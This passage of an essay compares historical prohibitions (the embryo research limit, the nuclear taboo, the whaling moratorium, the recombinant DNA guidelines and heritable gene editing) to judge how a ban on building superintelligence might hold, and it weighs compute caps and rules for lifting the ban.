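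The pressure on the limit probably owes little to people getting used to embryo research. Thompson says in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* that some people object to all of it, and that others told the regulator scientists should first learn more from the days they already have. What has changed is the limit's effect on research. It delayed none until 2016, but now it may delay work on miscarriage and infertility.

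### Weapons that nobody uses

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. A taboo against using them developed even though some of the officials in charge of the weapons wanted to get rid of it. In February 1953, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles urged the National Security Council to "break down this false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. Two years later, President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets, "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

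The taboo had always applied to anything nuclear, regardless of explosive power, so a smaller bomb was no closer to being acceptable. Dulles did have a respectable argument, because by the end of Eisenhower's presidency the smallest nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, which left no gap in explosive power at which to draw a line.

Defenders of the nuclear taboo also protected it in cases where breaking it might have done little harm. Engineers proposed using nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbors, and the decisive objection to the canals was that they would get the world used to nuclear explosions. In the 1970s, someone suggested generating electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling recalled that American experts rejected the idea unanimously, without bothering to argue.

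In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used one. By then, the record of restraint had become a reason not to break it. People had come to see it as normal that nuclear weapons went unused, so a shifting baseline can strengthen a prohibition as well as weaken it.

Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint between nuclear powers. Better evidence for a taboo comes from wars against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using them. Schelling allowed that this record of non-use might be luck rather than an achievement. It has now lasted more than 80 years, despite repeated Russian nuclear threats since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A treaty banning nuclear weapons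 came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The comparison with AI has an important limit, because the nuclear taboo covers using the weapons, not possessing them. While the taboo was growing stronger, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would forbid anyone to build it, and the line against building nuclear weapons has held much less well than the line against using them.

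### Zero whales

The moratorium on commercial whaling replaced a negotiable limit with a fixed one. For decades the International Whaling Commission set quotas in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale counted as two fin whales or six sei whales. Members argued over the total while whale populations shrank. In July 1982 the Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season.

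The decision was meant to be temporary. Its text called for a review by 1990 and for the Commission to consider setting other limits. It has lasted 40 years mainly because countries that want to change the limits need a three-quarters majority, and the whaling countries have never had one.

Whaling countries got around the moratorium on commercial whaling without overturning it. Norway had formally objected, so the moratorium didn't bind it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure, but from 1987 it caught whales under an exemption for scientific research and sold the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic program didn't qualify for the exemption. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission, rejoined with a reservation and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. In 2018 Japan proposed a return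 to commercial quotas and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the Commission the next year and began commercial whaling in its own waters.

The moratorium is still in force for everyone else. The three countries together now kill roughly a thousand whales a year or fewer for profit, down from more than 60,000 a year killed by all whalers in the early 1960s. The decline is partly because petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil and whales had become scarce. By 1982 most members had little to lose by voting for a catch limit of zero, and the moratorium failed to bind the countries that still wanted to hunt.

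### Recombinant DNA: erosion or learning?

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group of them called for a temporary halt to two types of experiment. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to replace the halt with safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier and prohibited a few altogether.

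Officials relaxed the guidelines again and again over the next six years. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, gives the dates:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | General revision, with a procedure for future changes |
| January 1980 | Weaker containment for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | Containment requirements lowered again, and less notification |
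| July 1981 | Exemption for research with *E. coli* K-12 |
| April 1982 | Further revision, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

There is some evidence that this was the slope that critics of small steps warn about. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes coordinated American and European efforts to relax the rules, and notes that the 1978 revision suggested shifting the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. NASA's managers did something similar on the night before the *Challenger* launch. The chance of profit also grew. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Genentech, a new biotechnology company, avoided the guidelines by making its insulin gene artificially instead of cloning a natural one. The historian Susan Wright traces the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain in her essay *Molecular Politics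 in a Global Economy* (2016). She argues that policy did not simply follow the scientific facts, because much was still uncertain when the controls fell.

The case for learning is stronger, though. After years of experiments without an accident of the kind people had feared, many scientists concluded that the early estimates of risk were exaggerated. An uneventful record is weak evidence by itself, but there was also direct evidence. Researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. (They published this in 1979, shortly after the first big revision, so some of the relaxation did run ahead of the published evidence.)

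In 1981 two scientists, one of them an organizer of the Asilomar conference, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee in charge rejected that proposal in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. That vote is hard to explain if its members were simply accepting each further relaxation of the rules.

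The guidelines were also hard to relax at first. The 1976 text had no procedure for revision. The ethicist LeRoy Walters suggests that this made any proposed change look like a violation, in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, who was NIH director at the time. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* describes the first revision as the end of a long struggle. Walters estimates that the whole episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

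The guidelines are still a condition of funding (NIH, 2026). In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards while reducing the burden on low-risk work, and it invited comments until October 19 (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The rules may therefore become broader after fifty years, which we wouldn't expect if step-by-step pressure only ever weakened them.

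The relaxation was mostly learning, in my reading of the dates, but the guidelines were never a fixed line in the first place.

Asilomar's participants had intended the strict early rules as a starting point, to be revised as evidence came in. The rules also slowed the work of collecting that evidence, as Fredrickson complained in his memoir, because scientists need to do some experiments to find out how risky they are.

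### Edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited. Many countries already prohibited such heritable changes, and the organizers of an international summit in 2015 had called it irresponsible to proceed until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad consensus in society. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has nearly the same two-condition structure. The summit's consensus condition soon weakened. In February 2017 a report by the US national academies concluded that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict criteria, which did not include broad consensus.

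The 2018 breach made the restraint stronger. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In 2019 scientists from seven countries called for a moratorium, including Paul Berg, who had led the organizers of Asilomar. *Trust in Science* points out that the two episodes began similarly, with informal discussions among scientists, then a published call for a ban on certain uses, then a large conference. Governments never adopted a worldwide moratorium, but the organizers of a 2023 summit still called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time".

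The pressure has since grown. Gene editing has become more precise, and doctors now treat patients with edits that their children can't inherit. By 2025, several startups were raising money to work on heritable editing, and professional societies responded by asking for a ten-year moratorium. At the end of that year, no government was known to have licensed a pregnancy from an edited embryo.

In 2015 Britain legalized mitochondrial donation, which is close to heritable genetic modification. A child inherits a small amount of DNA from a third person so that the mother doesn't pass on certain diseases, and girls born this way can pass the donated DNA to their own children. The government avoided a conflict with its opposition to genetic modification by defining the term to cover only changes to DNA in the cell's nucleus. The definition may have been sensible, and the treatment has helped families,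 but this is an example of how officials can leave a prohibition's wording unchanged and decide that a new technique falls outside it.

### Which lines held?

| Prohibition | Clarity of the line | Legal force | Profit from crossing | Dependence on the forbidden thing | Did capability grow by degrees? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo research | High: a number of days | National law | Modest | Low | Yes | 14 days in British law; 30 proposed |
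| Nuclear use | High: any use in war | Mostly custom | Military, not commercial | None on use, much on the threat of it | Yes | Unbroken since 1945 |
| Commercial whaling | High: zero | Treaty with opt-outs | Small by 1982 | Low in most countries | No, the industry was old | In force, but not for the main whaling countries |
| Recombinant DNA | Low: graded rules | Condition of funding | High and growing | Grew with the industry | Yes | Mostly relaxed by 1982 |
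| Heritable editing | High: a pregnancy | National law in many countries | Possibly high | None | Yes | Mostly intact since 2018 |
| Superintelligence | Low: a judgment about ability | Proposed only | Very high | None yet, but much on weaker AI | Yes | Not law |

The recombinant DNA rules were the vaguest of the five prohibitions and were relaxed the most, which fits Schelling's view. But they also restricted the most profitable activity, and the danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared. Any of these three factors could explain the relaxation. Gradual progress doesn't explain well which prohibitions held, since capability grew gradually in four of the cases and three of those prohibitions are still in place.

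Five cases are too few to estimate how often fixed prohibitions survive. If we generously count whaling as a survival, four of the five prohibitions survived, but even with a random sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. These cases weren't chosen at random, and they are famous partly because they lasted. A different list might include the Hague declaration of 1899, which banned dropping explosives from balloons and did nothing to prevent the bombing of cities a few decades later.

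Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, is more confident about precedents. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) lists nuclear technologies, space weapons and human bioengineering among the things governments have already limited, and proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Such a cap would make the line on superintelligence much clearer, since officials can count computing power much as they count days. Only a few companies make the specialized chips, so enforcement might also be easier than it was with whaling ships.

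An embryo on day 14 is at about the same stage of development now as in 1990, but better methods let developers build a more capable AI model each year with the same amount of computing power. A fixed cap on computing power would therefore gradually permit more dangerous systems. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain the same limit on capability, and each reduction would be a new political fight with the companies.

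Those companies would have far more at stake than anyone did in the five cases. Aguirre describes the prize as a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output. By comparison, Genentech's early work on insulin used $100,000 of venture capital. Nobody depends on superintelligence yet, which helps a ban, but many people depend on the AI just below it. The firms that sell that AI already have money and lobbyists, as the marijuana sellers do in Volokh's example.

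Like the 14-day rule, a ban on superintelligence would forbid something that nobody can yet do. Even if it held for several years, we would learn little about its strength until a company was able to cross the line. He Jiankui's heritable editing experiment affected three children, and governments could respond by punishing him and tightening the law. But if supporters of a ban are right about superintelligence, there may be nobody in a position to respond after the first breach.

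The whaling moratorium can be lifted only by a three-quarters majority. That rule is worth copying in a ban on superintelligence because it would put the burden of winning support on those who want to lift the ban. The moratorium also let countries opt out, which a ban on superintelligence should not allow. The moratorium could work with opt-outs because Norway's hunt didn't stop other countries from protecting whales, but a ban on superintelligence would fail if even one country able to build it left.
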